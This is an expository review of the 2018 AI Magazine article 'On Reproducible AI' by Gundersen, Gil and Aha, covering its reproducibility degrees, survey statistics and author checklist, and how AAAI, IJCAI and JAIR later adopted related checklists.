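# "On Reproducible AI" (2018): Gundersen, Gil and Aha's recommendations for open and reproducible AI research

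## The problem in 2018: AI papers did not say enough to be reproduced

*On Reproducible AI* (2018), by Odd Erik Gundersen, Yolanda Gil and David Aha, sets out how researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) should document their experiments so that other people can reproduce them. It appeared in the autumn 2018 issue of *AI Magazine*, the quarterly of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI describes the magazine as a place for expository articles that people outside the particular subject can follow, and this article is of that kind. It briefly explains what was wrong with AI papers, then gives authors a checklist for fixing it.

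Gundersen was chief AI officer at TrønderEnergi, a Norwegian power company (now Aneo), and a part-time associate professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Gil is a research professor at the University of Southern California, where she works at the Information Sciences Institute. The institute reported in August 2020 that she had been president of AAAI for the previous two years. Aha had worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory since 1992, according to a biography from Lehigh University's I-DISC, and in 2018 led a section of the Navy's AI research centre. He had also launched the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning datasets.

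The article was Gundersen's idea. He recalls in his *Curriculum Vitae* that he started the collaboration with Gil and Aha at AAAI's 2018 conference, just before he presented a survey of AI papers there. He had carried out the survey with Sigbjørn Kjensmo, a master's student, and it provides most of the article's evidence that AI papers gave too little detail to be reproduced.

### Why a computer experiment can be hard to repeat

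AI experiments can be hard to reproduce, even though most run entirely on computers and should be easier to repeat than experiments with cells or chemicals. One obstacle is randomness, which Gundersen discusses in an essay for the OECD, *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*. Many learning programs start from random numbers and process their data in random order, so two runs of the same program produce slightly different models. If a researcher reports only the best run, others may never get the same result.

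To reproduce a result, a reader also needs the hyperparameters, which are the values a researcher sets before training, such as how large a step the program takes when it corrects an error. If the paper omits them, the reader has to guess. Results can depend on the operating system, software libraries and processor too, sometimes enough to reverse a conclusion. Gundersen gives two examples in a column for AAAI's online magazine. Prabhat Nagarajan and colleagues got a learning program to give identical results every time on one computer's graphics processor. On a second computer, the results were again identical from run to run, but completely different from those on the first. A team of weather modellers found that changing the operating system, compiler or hardware altered their simulations as much as changing the starting weather did.

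All of this assumes that the reader has the code and data. Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting tried to run the code behind 402 computer science papers. They succeeded with 32.3% of them without help and 48.3% after writing to the authors.

### Three degrees of reproducibility

For their survey in *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) needed a definition of reproducibility that they could turn into measurements. They define it as the ability of an independent team to produce the same results with the same AI method, using the original team's documentation. The AI method is the abstract technique, and the implementation is the code that carries it out. The distinction matters because a result that depends on one implementation provides little evidence about the technique.

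They then distinguish three degrees of reproducibility by what the independent team reuses. A program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs can illustrate them.

- A result is **Experiment Reproducible** (R1) if the same implementation gives the same result on the same data. The second team runs the original code on the original photographs, and the output should match exactly, apart from differences due to hardware.
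- It is **Data Reproducible** (R2) if a different implementation gives the same result on the same data. The second team writes its own program from the published description and keeps the photographs. Small numerical differences are acceptable.
- It is **Method Reproducible** (R3) if a different implementation gives consistent results on different data. The second team writes its own program and collects new photographs. Nobody expects identical numbers at this point; the new results have to support the same hypothesis.

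Method Reproducible research needs only a description of the method, Data Reproducible research also needs the data, and Experiment Reproducible research needs both plus the code and the experimental setup. Generality decreases as these requirements increase, because a result reproduced with new code and new data holds more widely than one reproduced by rerunning the old program. The names are safer to use than the numbers, because slides on NTNU's website from a later tutorial by Gundersen reverse the order, with R1 for a written description alone and R4 for text, code and data together.

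### What the survey counted

Gundersen and Kjensmo took 400 papers from two leading conferences, 100 each from AAAI 2014, AAAI 2016, and the 2013 and 2016 meetings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). They chose the papers at random, except for 50 from IJCAI 2013. Gundersen reviewed the first 50 papers and Kjensmo the other 350. They analyzed only the 325 papers that reported empirical work.

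For each paper they answered 16 yes/no questions, or variables, in three groups that they call factors: Method, Data and Experiment. Three of the data variables concern the usual division of a dataset into a training set, from which the program learns, a validation set for adjusting its settings, and a test set for the final measurement. The percentages below are from the slides of a later keynote by Gundersen, *How can we know it is shoulders we stand on?*

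| Factor | Variable | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Explicit statement of the problem | 47% |
| Method | Explicit statement of the objective | 22% |
| Method | Explicit statement of the research method | 2% |
| Method | Explicit statement of the research questions | 6% |
| Method | Pseudocode (the method's steps in structured, code-like prose) | 54% |
| Data | Training set shared | 56% |
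| Data | Validation set shared | 16% |
| Data | Test set shared | 30% |
| Data | Program's output shared | 4% |
| Experiment | Explicit statement of a hypothesis | 5% |
| Experiment | Explicit statement of a prediction | 1% |
| Experiment | Code for the AI method shared | 8% |
| Experiment | Hardware specified | 27% |
| Experiment | Software dependencies specified | 16% |
| Experiment | Experimental setup described, including hyperparameters | 69% |
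| Experiment | Code for the experiment shared | 6% |

Only three of the sixteen exceed 50%, and two of those need careful reading. Gundersen and Kjensmo recorded whether authors described their setup, but did not check whether the description was complete enough to run the experiment. Gundersen notes in his column that they also did not check how many of the papers with shared data used a standard public dataset, which takes an author no extra effort. Even so, more than half of the papers came with training data, while only about one in twelve came with the code of the method under test.

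Individual papers were also poorly documented. Gundersen and colleagues report in the 2018 article that only one of 325 papers included training, validation and test sets as well as results, and that about 90% included no more than three of the seven Experiment variables.

### From sixteen answers to three scores

Each degree of reproducibility has a matching score between 0 and 1, with a D in its name for "degree". Gundersen and Kjensmo first work out the share of "yes" answers within each factor, and then average the factors that the degree requires:

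- R1D = (Method + Data + Experiment) / 3
- R2D = (Method + Data) / 2
- R3D = Method

The general formula can weight each factor differently, but in the survey they weighted all three equally. Suppose a paper has 3 of the 5 Method variables, 2 of the 4 Data variables and 2 of the 7 Experiment variables. The shares are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.29, so R1D is 0.46, R2D is 0.55 and R3D is 0.60.

The 2018 article describes R1D more loosely, as the average of all the variables. Taken literally, that would give 7 out of 16, or 0.44. The gap is small here, but the two rules weight the variables differently. When the factors count equally, one more Data variable adds 1/12 to the score and one more Experiment variable adds only 1/21, so sharing a test set raises the score more than sharing code does.

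The 325 papers averaged 0.24 for R1D, 0.25 for R2D and 0.26 for R3D. Gundersen and Kjensmo also tried a strict version, in which a paper passes a degree only if it has every variable the degree requires. No paper passed at any degree, because none had all five Method variables.

### Did documentation improve?

Gundersen and Kjensmo tested two hypotheses: that AI researchers did not document their work well enough for others to reproduce it, and that documentation had improved over time. In their abstract, they write "Improvement over time is found" and conclude that both hypotheses were supported. A few months later, in *AI Magazine*, Gundersen, Gil and Aha described the trends in the same data as unclear. The average scores for each meeting are below, with margins of error from 0.02 to 0.04.

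| Score | IJCAI 2013 | IJCAI 2016 | AAAI 2014 | AAAI 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1D | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| R2D | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| R3D | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The claim of improvement comes from pooling the two conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. Between the 2013–2014 papers and the 2016 papers, R1D rose from 0.21 to 0.27, which was statistically significant. The rise in R2D was not significant, and R3D did not change. Nearly all of the rise came from IJCAI, where R1D and R2D both increased significantly. At AAAI, R2D and R3D fell slightly, but not significantly.

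The more cautious reading looks right. The data support little more than an improvement at IJCAI and none at AAAI, because each conference has data from only two years, and the IJCAI trend starts from 2013, the one year in which half of the sample was not random.

### What the scores leave out

The largest limitation is that Gundersen and Kjensmo measured only documentation and did not try to reproduce any results. They concluded that current practice makes most published results irreproducible, which goes further than their data support. Poor documentation makes failure more likely, but only attempts at reproduction can show how often it happens. Such attempts came later, including one by Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. "On Reproducible AI" draws the more modest conclusion that AI researchers did not document their work systematically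 or fully enough to support reproducibility.

Gundersen and colleagues also concede some problems with the variables themselves. Six of the sixteen required an explicit statement. For example, a paper got credit for its problem only if it contained a phrase like "to address this problem, we propose", however obvious the problem was from the rest of the text. Gundersen and Kjensmo had defended this rule because it let them judge hundreds of papers quickly and consistently, and because they think scientific writing should be that explicit anyway. Similarly, every paper without pseudocode lost the point for it, even if prose described the method just as well. Some variables, such as problem, objective and research questions, may also overlap.

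These concessions affect the Method factor most, since it consists of four explicit statements plus pseudocode. A paper released with all its datasets and code, the full setup, the software dependencies and the hardware details might be the easiest in the sample to rerun. If it used none of the expected phrases, gave no pseudocode and did not include the program's raw output, it would still score only 0.49 on R1D and zero on R3D.

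The results also depend on how the variables are grouped. In *Standing on the Feet of Giants*, Gundersen (2019) reanalysed the data with small corrections and moved hypothesis, prediction and experimental setup from Experiment to Method. Gundersen's reason was that anyone working from the text alone needs a description of the experiment. After these changes, the number of papers with no Method variables fell from 67 to 18, and average R1D fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

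So the composite scores deserve less weight than the plain counts. For example, 92% of authors had not released the code of their method, and that figure does not depend on anybody's choice of words.

### Why authors and readers want different things

Gundersen and colleagues attribute thin documentation to conflicting incentives. Readers who want to check a result prefer the original team to share everything, because full documentation saves them work and makes the result easier to trust. But each extra item is more work for the original team. The team may also see an advantage in sharing less, because outsiders who succeed with only a description of the method show that it works with other code and data. This is stronger evidence for the method than a successful rerun. Readers therefore lean towards Experiment Reproducible research and authors towards Method Reproducible research, and pressure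 to publish pushes authors further towards sharing less.

The point about effort is convincing, but the point about generality is less so, because fuller documentation includes everything in the lesser kinds. A team that receives the code and data can still set them aside, write its own program and collect new data, so authors who share everything can still earn the stronger endorsement. Sharing does take them time, and they may lose a head start. In *Standing on the Feet of Giants*, Gundersen adds that shared code brings questions to answer and errors to fix long after publication and lets rivals build quickly on the work, and that publishers, funders and hiring committees offered little or nothing in return.

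Companies might have still more reason to hold back, and Gundersen used the survey data to compare academic papers with those that had industry or other non-academic co-authors. The academic papers did better on 15 of the 16 variables and tied on the other. For instance, 61% of them shared training data, compared with 40% of the rest. But the second group had only 57 papers, and the difference was statistically significant for just three variables: training data, hardware and an explicit hypothesis. Few papers in either group shared method code, with 9% of academic papers doing so and 5% of the rest.

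If incentives are the problem, better habits among individual researchers will not be enough. Gundersen and colleagues accept this, and argue that funders, employers and publishers must also reward reproducible work.

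## What the 2018 article asked of authors, reviewers and publishers

"On Reproducible AI" centers on a numbered checklist for authors, with groups of items on data, source code, AI methods and experiments. The degree of reproducibility determines how many of the groups a paper has to satisfy.

| Group | Items | Experiment Reproducible | Data Reproducible | Method Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
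| Data | 1–5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source code | 6–10 | Yes | No | No |
| AI methods | 11–13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experiments | 14–23 | Yes | No | No |

Research must satisfy three items on the list to be Method Reproducible, eight to be Data Reproducible, and all of them to be Experiment Reproducible. In their manuscript, Gundersen and colleagues refer to 20 recommendations but number 23 of them.

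Items 11 to 13 look too few for Method Reproducible research. A second team has to judge whether its findings support the original hypothesis, but the hypothesis, the setup and the original results are all in the experiments group of items. An author could therefore satisfy all three items and leave that team with nothing to compare its findings against. Gundersen's 2019 regrouping of the survey variables addresses most of this gap.

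### Where the advice came from

Much of the checklist comes from earth science. In March 2015, thirteen early-career geoscientists met a group of researchers working on digital publishing at Gil's institute. *An introduction to the special issue on geoscience papers of the future* (David, Gil and colleagues) describes the idea that came out of the meeting, an article that comes with its data, its software and a record of how the two produced each figure. *Towards the Geoscience Paper of the Future* (Gil, David and colleagues, 2016) then explains how to write one. Its checklist has twenty recommendations, which may explain the stray "20" in the 2018 manuscript. Gundersen, Gil and Aha acknowledge drawing on this work, and the same US National Science Foundation grant partly funded both projects.

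They also build on the FAIR principles, which Mark Wilkinson and colleagues published in 2016. Under these principles, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. Metadata and identifiers help people find data, a public repository gives them access, and a licence lets them reuse it. No item directly covers interoperability, for instance by recommending standard file formats.

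The items on the problem, pseudocode, hypothesis, prediction, setup and hardware come instead from Gundersen and Kjensmo's survey, whose variables they match. The 2018 checklist is roughly the geoscientists' advice on sharing plus the survey's criteria for scientific writing. It omits the geoscience checklist's useful advice to supply test data with the expected output, so that a newcomer can tell whether the software is working.

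### Data and source code: items 1 to 10

The checklist asks the same five things of data (items 1 to 5) and of source code (items 6 to 10).

The article asks authors to put their data and code in shared repositories (items 1 and 6), such as Zenodo, figshare or Dataverse for data and GitHub or Bitbucket for code. Offering to send the data on request is a poor substitute. Gil and colleagues cite a study of a journal with a clear data-sharing policy, in which only one in ten authors supplied their data when asked.

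Authors should then add basic metadata (items 2 and 7), including at least a title, the creators and a date, so that others can find and understand the material. They should also attach a licence (items 3 and 8) stating what readers may do with the material. For data, the article recommends two Creative Commons licences, CC-BY, which allows any reuse with credit, and CC0, which sets no conditions. For code, it recommends the MIT or Apache v2 licence, which also allow unlimited reuse with credit. Copyright covers code from the moment somebody writes it, so without a licence readers have to guess whether they may use a public file.

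A persistent identifier (items 4 and 9) protects against dead links. Authors often link to a personal or laboratory web page, which can disappear when they change jobs or someone redesigns the site. According to studies that Gil and colleagues cite, most articles with such links have at least one broken link within two years. Lecture slides from NTNU (2023) still list outdated web addresses among the causes of irreproducible research.

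The article suggests two kinds of identifier. A digital object identifier (DOI) is a code that a repository gives to a deposited item. A persistent URL (PURL) is a web address that forwards readers to the file's current location. Anyone can create a PURL, but its owner has to update the forwarding address whenever the file moves, or the link will break. The repository handles these updates for a DOI.

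For code, the identifier should point to the exact version used for the paper. Programmers keep changing their code after publication, so a reader who downloads the latest version may be running a different program. GitHub can store a chosen version permanently in Zenodo, which issues a DOI for it. Authors should also cite data and code in the reference list (items 5 and 10), so that readers know which files the paper used and the people who made them get credit.

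Gundersen and colleagues illustrate all this with *Towards Continuous Scientific Data Analysis and Hypothesis Evolution*, a paper that Gil and seven co-authors presented at AAAI's 2017 conference. The team made three deposits on Zenodo, each with its own DOI and citation:

- sample datasets, credited to Ravali Adusumilli
- version 1.0.0 of a program called DISK, credited to Varun Ratnakar
- a bundle of workflows and execution details, credited to Adusumilli, Ratnakar, Daniel Garijo, Gil and Parag Mallick

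The names show why separate citations matter. Anyone who cites the paper credits all eight authors equally, while anyone who cites DISK credits Ratnakar.

### AI methods: items 11 to 13

Authors should state the problem that their method solves (item 11), outline the idea in words (item 12) and give pseudocode (item 13). As a good example of a problem statement, the article quotes a 2016 paper on image recognition by Kaiming He and colleagues, who write "we address the degradation problem" and then explain it. The outline should describe the method's inputs and outputs, which Gundersen and colleagues think AI authors already do well. If a system is too complex for detailed pseudocode, a summary of its flow is enough.

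The outline and the pseudocode are mainly for a team that writes its own version of the program and needs something to check it against. The team might learn from an outline that a program for telling cats from dogs corrects itself as it processes photographs. Pseudocode would show whether it does so after every photograph or after every hundred, which can change the result.

### Experiments: items 14 to 23

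The first six items in this group concern the reasoning behind an experiment. Authors should:

- state their hypotheses before other details of the study (item 14)
- say what outcome they predict (item 15)
- describe the setup and the reasons for it, including why they ran a particular number of tests (item 16)
- present the results and the analysis (item 17)
- say whether the analysis supports the hypotheses (item 18)
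- justify their choice of datasets, design and measures (item 19)

The article warns against "hypothesis myopia", which means collecting only evidence that is bound to support one's idea. An experiment should include conditions that could lead the researcher to reject the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher believes that a new program beats an old one because it copes better with poor light. The researcher would then predict that it will win on dark photographs and tie on bright ones. If it wins by the same margin on both, the program is better but the explanation is probably wrong, and readers can see this because the paper states the prediction.

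However, item 14 only governs the order of presentation, so a researcher can still look at the results, think of a hypothesis that fits and put it at the top. Preregistration, in which researchers register their hypothesis and plan before running the experiment, would make this much harder, but the checklist does not include it.

A **workflow** (item 20) describes the steps of an experiment in a form that a computer can read. For the cat and dog program, one step might shrink the photographs to a standard size, another train the program, and another test it. The workflow records the software, settings, input and output of each step, and the output of one step can be the input of the next. Papers that only name their software usually leave out the settings. Scripts and electronic notebooks can do the same job, though they are less modular.

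An **execution trace** (item 21) records one run of the workflow, with its settings and its initial, intermediate and final data. A team that trains its program ten times with different settings has one workflow and ten traces. Gil and colleagues distinguish reproducing a result, which requires a new run, from inspecting it, which requires only reading the trace. If an experiment needs a very large computer, most readers may only be able to inspect it.

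Some experiments are hard to automate from start to finish. The later REFORMS checklist, from Princeton University, asks for a script that reproduces every result in a paper, but acknowledges in a footnote that this is "a high bar" and may be impossible if the analysis ran on an academic computing cluster.

Authors should also specify their hardware (item 22) and, where it matters, the operating system and software libraries. A container, which packages a program with the software it needs, can record much of this automatically. For complex experiments, authors should publish and cite each part separately (item 23), so that someone who reuses only the workflow can say so.

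Despite its length, the list omits random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), the spread of results across repeated runs, and how authors divided their data into training and test sets. A full set of traces would reveal these, but an author who reports a single number from the best run could still claim to have met item 17. Other checklists are more specific. One by Joelle Pineau and colleagues has items on error bars and the range of hyperparameters that authors considered. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023), a review that merges several checklists, takes its entry on error bars from theirs.

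The article's recommendations also leave out trained models. In *AI Research Is Software*, a talk at a 2019 workshop on reproducible AI, the speaker urged researchers to release them because training and tuning take so much time and money. With the finished model, other people could at least check its results on the published test data.

### Requests to everyone else

This documentation takes up space and takes time to check. Gundersen and colleagues suggest putting it in appendices, which would have no length limit in electronic publications. Reviewers would not have to assess the appendices but could check them quickly. Gundersen and colleagues also want editors and program chairs, who run a conference's paper selection, to build the recommendations into AAAI's review forms. Their published abstract ends with a request to reviewers alone.

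It is easier to ask busy reviewers for a quick check, but a quick check doesn't show much. A reviewer can see in a minute that a paper links to its code, but would need much longer to find out whether the code runs and produces the numbers in the paper.

"On Reproducible AI" recommends that publishers provide the extra space and that AAAI's leadership encourage reproducible work. The leadership could also offer templates for the appendices and a list of recommended data repositories, as a coalition of earth and space science publishers had already done. Tenure committees, which decide whether academics get permanent posts, should give weight to published data and code. This last request matters most for the incentive problem, but AAAI has the least control over it because universities make those decisions.

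The article also recommends structured abstracts, which are common in medical journals. The proposed form has five labelled parts: motivation, objective, method, results and conclusion. Gundersen, Gil and Aha argue that this structure makes papers easier to read and compare, and forces researchers to organise their thinking. They cite no study for either effect. Their own abstract follows the form, and they offer the 2018 survey's abstract as a model for empirical work.

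In that abstract, Gundersen and Kjensmo add separate labels for their hypotheses and their interpretation of the results. With these labels, a reader can quickly find the claim of improvement over time, but has to read the full paper to learn how uneven that improvement was.

### What authors were to get in return

Gundersen and colleagues list ten benefits for authors who follow the advice, including credit for data and code, more citations, better chances of funding, a longer CV, easier reuse of their own past work and more rigorous students.

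Gundersen, Gil and Aha cite evidence for only one of the ten claims, that well-documented articles receive more citations. The evidence is a 2007 study by Heather Piwowar and colleagues, which found that papers that shared detailed research data tended to be cited more. Sharing data is narrower than good documentation, and the study does not prove that sharing caused the citations. Well-funded laboratories might both share more data and attract more attention.

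The geoscience paper supports two of the other claims. The article says sponsors increasingly demand openness, and Gil and colleagues report that the National Science Foundation planned to require publication of all research products from grants awarded after January 2016. They also describe WaveLab, a mathematics laboratory that released data and code with its papers for more than a decade. Its head considered this a key reason for becoming one of the five most-cited authors in mathematics in the 1990s. That is encouraging, but it is only one successful person's account. The benefits to a researcher's own filing seem plausible without a study, but the claim about attracting better students is harder to accept without further evidence.

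The field as a whole would also benefit, because AI systems could analyse the scientific literature in much more detail if papers cited their data and code explicitly and came with machine-readable workflows. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, including Gundersen, return to this idea and to the Geoscience Paper of the Future in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). They point out that AI tools for checking and reproducing papers already exist but have to work around incomplete and unstructured documentation.

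### How much work is it?

Gundersen and colleagues say that authors can follow the checklist with little effort. As evidence they give the Zenodo example, in which the team got a DOI and a ready-made citation just by uploading its files, and adding names and a licence took "negligible effort". They don't say how many hours the work takes. Later they quote the researcher Irakli Loladze, who compares reproducibility to brushing one's teeth and says that it increases the workload by 30%, which is a lot for a researcher with a conference deadline.

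Several geoscientists had already applied the guidelines to their own papers after the 2015 meeting. David and colleagues report that the geoscientists found this harder than they had expected. In every resulting paper, they stressed the added burden but also praised the benefits. The work was hardest when files were large and varied, when data came from old studies, and when authors started after publication. Authors also needed to discuss licensing with their co-authors early.

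AI researchers should find some of this easier because they are usually comfortable with code, and many use public datasets that somebody else has already documented. But the Zenodo example only shows that depositing finished files takes little effort. It gives little indication of how long it takes to clean up code, write a workflow or save traces from hundreds of runs, and the geoscientists' experience suggests that these tasks take most of the effort. The article's estimate is probably right for items 1 to 10 and too low for items 20 and 21.

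Poor documentation also takes up time, usually other people's. *Better reporting for better research* (2015), an editorial in *BMC Neuroscience*, reports that when Phil Bourne asked what it would take to reproduce a computational biology paper from his own laboratory, the answer was 280 hours, or seven working weeks. If several teams want to build on a paper, a few extra days of documentation by its author could easily save more time than they take. Whether authors will spend those days depends largely on how publishers and tenure committees respond to the 2018 article's requests.

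### Research that authors cannot share or repeat

Ashok Goel, then editor of *AI Magazine*, raised a different difficulty at the 2019 workshop. His slides, *Comments on Reproducible AI* (Goel, 2019), compared three research projects. The first consisted of programs that solve Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual puzzle test. He judged it reproducible because it had precisely specified algorithms and a standard dataset. The second, interactive software that helps school and college students learn scientific modelling, was difficult to reproduce because it relied on third-party data and the groups of students varied. In the third, a robot learned a task from a single human demonstration, and people vary enormously in how they demonstrate things.

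Gundersen, Gil and Aha say that authors who cannot meet a recommendation should briefly explain why. Acceptable reasons include proprietary or sensitive data, collaborators who do not want to disclose details, a lack of resources for storing large datasets, and an unreasonable burden on authors. Authors may also hold back data and code until they have finished the research or published the paper. Coakley and colleagues take much the same position eight years later. They want sharing to be the default, want anyone who cannot share to explain why, and consider fully open data neither realistic nor desirable because of privacy.

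An explanation is a reasonable response to the problem of third-party data, but it does not help with human variation. Even if the robotics team published every recording and every line of code, another team with new volunteers might get a different result. Such work needs the Method Reproducible standard. To apply it, the second team has to know who the participants were and how the researchers recruited and instructed them. None of the 23 items explicitly covers this information, and Gundersen notes in his OECD essay that written reports of non-computational experiments often omit details that could affect the results.

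The rule also does not specify who decides whether an explanation is good enough, and the article contains no guidance for reviewers on handling a weak one. Almost any author could cite "unreasonable burden" as a reason.

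## From recommendations to conference and journal rules, 2019 to 2026

Gundersen, Gil and Aha wanted program chairs to build their recommendations into AAAI's review forms, and by the end of 2020 AAAI had a reproducibility checklist for authors. It probably helped that Gil was AAAI's president for most of that time, including when the article urged the association's leadership to encourage reproducible work. AAAI lists her as president from 2018 to 2020, and she then served as past president until 2022.

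### Two workshops, 2019 and 2020

Gil and Gundersen organized a workshop on reproducible AI at AAAI's conference in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, with Satinder Singh and Joelle Pineau as cochairs. Its aim was to draw up a roadmap for AAAI's own conferences and publications, so AAAI asked participants to read Pineau's machine learning checklist and the 2018 recommendations beforehand.

Gundersen wrote the account of the day in Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues (2019), *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference*. Joel Grus of the Allen Institute for AI disagreed with the 2018 article about electronic notebooks. The article had accepted them as a way to document a workflow, but Grus argued that they make results harder to reproduce. In the panel discussion, Pascal Van Hentenryck presented figures showing that papers with supplementary material were more likely to be accepted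 at the 2019 conference. This doesn't show that the supplements helped, since authors careful enough to include them may also write better papers. Van Hentenryck also argued that AAAI could make publication depend on reproducibility, which Gundersen called a controversial view. Over the next seven years, AAAI came much closer to requiring this.

The day ended with a working session in which four groups listed what authors, reviewers and others could do. The session ran an hour over and produced recommendations and a roadmap.

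A year later AAAI still had no official advice for authors, as the organizers of the second workshop acknowledged on AAAI's page for the event. They aimed to finish recommendations in time for the 2021 conference. Gundersen and Aha chaired the workshop, held in New York on 7 February 2020, with Daniel Garijo, one of Gil's colleagues at the University of Southern California. Pineau returned to speak about the reproducibility program she had helped run at NeurIPS 2019, a large machine learning conference.

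The organizers also invited researchers to try to reproduce papers from earlier AAAI conferences and to comment on each of the "24 variables" in the 2018 article. The article has 16 variables and 23 checklist items, so it isn't clear which list they meant.

### The guidelines and the first AAAI checklist

In 2020 Gundersen and Gil wrote *General Guidelines for Making Empirical AI Research Reproducible* with Mausam, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. Mausam was a program co-chair of AAAI's conference and so had a direct say in how it selected papers. In a January 2021 tutorial, *IJCAI2020 Tutorial on Making Your AI Research Reproducible*, Gundersen predicted that AAAI and IJCAI would adopt the guidelines "in one form or another" over the coming years. AAAI had by then already introduced a checklist for its 2021 conference, AAAI-21.

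Gundersen reproduces that checklist in his slides for *Making Your Research Reproducible*. It has four parts: the paper as a whole, theoretical contributions, datasets and computational experiments. The first part covers whether the authors state their claims clearly, explain how the results support them, identify limitations, and outline their methods or give pseudocode.

The main evidence that AAAI based its checklist on the 2018 article's recommendations is a statement to that effect in *Improving Reproducibility in AI Research* (Gundersen, Helmert and Hoos, 2024). Gundersen co-wrote both works, so the statement is first-hand but not independent. The checklist's contents only partly support it. Several AAAI-21 questions have no equivalent in the 2018 list but closely resemble questions in Pineau's checklist, whose April 2020 version appears in McGill University's *The Machine Learning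 Reproducibility Checklist* (2020). Both checklists ask for the number of runs, the range of hyperparameters tried, and the variation in results as well as the average. The organizers of the first workshop had pointed participants to both the 2018 list and Pineau's, so AAAI's checklist probably draws on both.

IJCAI (2020) listed the AAAI-21 checklist as a source for its 2021 conference guidelines, along with NeurIPS's checklist and a report by Pineau and colleagues. IJCAI added some practical requests, including a README file that explains the code and the exact commands used to produce each table and figure.

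### JAIR's four measures

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), a free online journal founded in 1993, followed with its own checklist in December 2024. Malte Helmert was then editor-in-chief, and Holger Hoos had held the post when the two of them and Gundersen first wrote their editorial. They based the checklist on AAAI's, with further guidance from Pineau's, and announced it with three other measures. As far as they knew, no AI journal had used a reproducibility checklist before.

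The checklist has 33 questions, but authors skip the parts on theory, experiments or data that do not apply. They can answer "no" and still have their article accepted, as long as the article makes clear why something is missing or irrelevant. Authors are asked to confirm that they have not hidden unsuccessful experiments, and to provide the raw results of every experiment, before any averaging. The request for raw results is the closest that any of these later forms comes to the execution traces in the 2018 article.

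**Structured abstracts** are optional and have five parts, almost the same as those the 2018 article proposed. That article cited no study of whether structured abstracts help, but Gundersen and colleagues cite a 1997 study by James Hartley and Matthew Sydes that found them more readable. To demonstrate the format, Gundersen and colleagues rewrote the abstract of a prize-winning 2008 JAIR article about SATzilla, a program that picks the best solver for each logic problem.

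**Badges** appear beside an article on JAIR's website. There are four:

- *Open data*, if all the data is in a public repository that will last. The editorial warns against authors' institutional web pages and recommends JAIR's own appendices or Zenodo.
- *Open source*, if the same is true of the code, with the exact version identified.
- *Reproducible research*, if the article qualifies for both of these and deals satisfactorily with the rest of the checklist.
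- *Independently reproduced*, if another team has confirmed the findings in a published report.

The article's associate editor decides on the first three during normal review, so older articles cannot get them. Any JAIR article can earn the fourth, and JAIR can withdraw it if a later attempt fails.

An article earns the fourth badge through a reproducibility report. A team with no conflict of interest picks any JAIR article, tries to reproduce its results and submits a report on what happened, including what was easy, what was difficult and whether the original authors had to help. The report must also state whether the team worked from the text alone, from the text with either the code or the data, or from all three. JAIR may use a single reviewer, and it gives the original authors four weeks to write a response, which it publishes alongside the report. It can also publish reports of failed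 attempts.

Researchers get little reward for repeating other people's work, a problem that the reports address but a checklist can't. The editors worried that few people would cite the reports and that this would lower JAIR's citation statistics. They considered a separate journal but chose JAIR itself to show that the reports count as real contributions.

There is little sign that the badges or reports are in use. JAIR's editors reject any article submitted without a completed checklist. The journal's submission rules also encourage structured abstracts, but they do not mention badges or reports. In July 2026 JAIR's website listed the reproducibility initiative among its news items but had no section for reports. López-Moreno, Dolores-Cuenca and Kim (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification by Journals is Possible*, surveyed eleven journals, including JAIR, and found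 none that was verifying results after publication. They proposed that journals accept verification reports from outsiders and award badges for them, a scheme very close to the one JAIR had announced a year earlier. They describe JAIR's checklist but not its reports, so they may have missed the scheme, or it may not yet have produced any reports.

JAIR's rules exclude online appendices from review, although the checklist allows authors to put their code and data there. A reviewer who follows that rule has no basis for confirming an open source badge. JAIR also doesn't require authors to publish their completed checklists, so readers may never see the answers. The editors planned to review all four measures at least every two years, so the first review is due in December 2026.

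### The 2018 list and the AAAI-26 checklist compared

The checklist that AAAI (2025) published for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, has 28 questions, plus three that determine which parts apply. The answer options for most questions are "yes", "partial" and "no". The table compares the checklist with the 23 items from Gundersen and colleagues.

| Items | 2018 article | AAAI-26 checklist |
|---|---|---|
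| 1, 6 | Data and code in a shared repository | Partly: new data and code in an appendix, then public on publication; no mention of a repository |
| 2, 7 | Metadata for data and code | Missing |
| 3, 8 | Licences for data and code | Kept, but the licence need only allow free use for research |
| 4, 9 | Persistent identifiers for data and code | Missing |
| 5, 10 | Citations for data and code | Partly: existing datasets only |
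| 11 | Statement of the problem | Missing |
| 12, 13 | Conceptual outline and pseudocode | Kept, but either one is enough |
| 14 | Hypotheses stated first | Partly: authors must separate hypotheses and opinions from facts |
| 15 | Predicted outcome | Missing |
| 16 | Setup and the reasons for it | Partly: final hyperparameters and number of runs, without reasons |
| 17 | Results and analysis | Kept, in more detail |
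| 18 | Whether the analysis supports the hypotheses | Missing |
| 19 | Reasons for datasets, design and measures | Kept for datasets and measures, not for design |
| 20 | Workflow | Missing |
| 21 | Execution traces | Missing |
| 22 | Hardware | Kept, with memory, operating system and software versions |
| 23 | Separate citation of complex experiments | Missing |

Ten of the 23 items have no counterpart among the AAAI-26 questions. Most of them concern the long-term availability of data and code or the reasoning behind an experiment. Authors can truthfully answer "yes" to every question and still put their code on a laboratory web page that disappears two years later, or leave out what they expected to find.

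Anonymous review may partly explain the loss of persistent identifiers. AAAI's reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, and a normal Zenodo deposit names its creators. But anonymity only keeps authors from citing their deposit when they submit. AAAI-26 already asked about release on publication, and could have asked for a DOI then.

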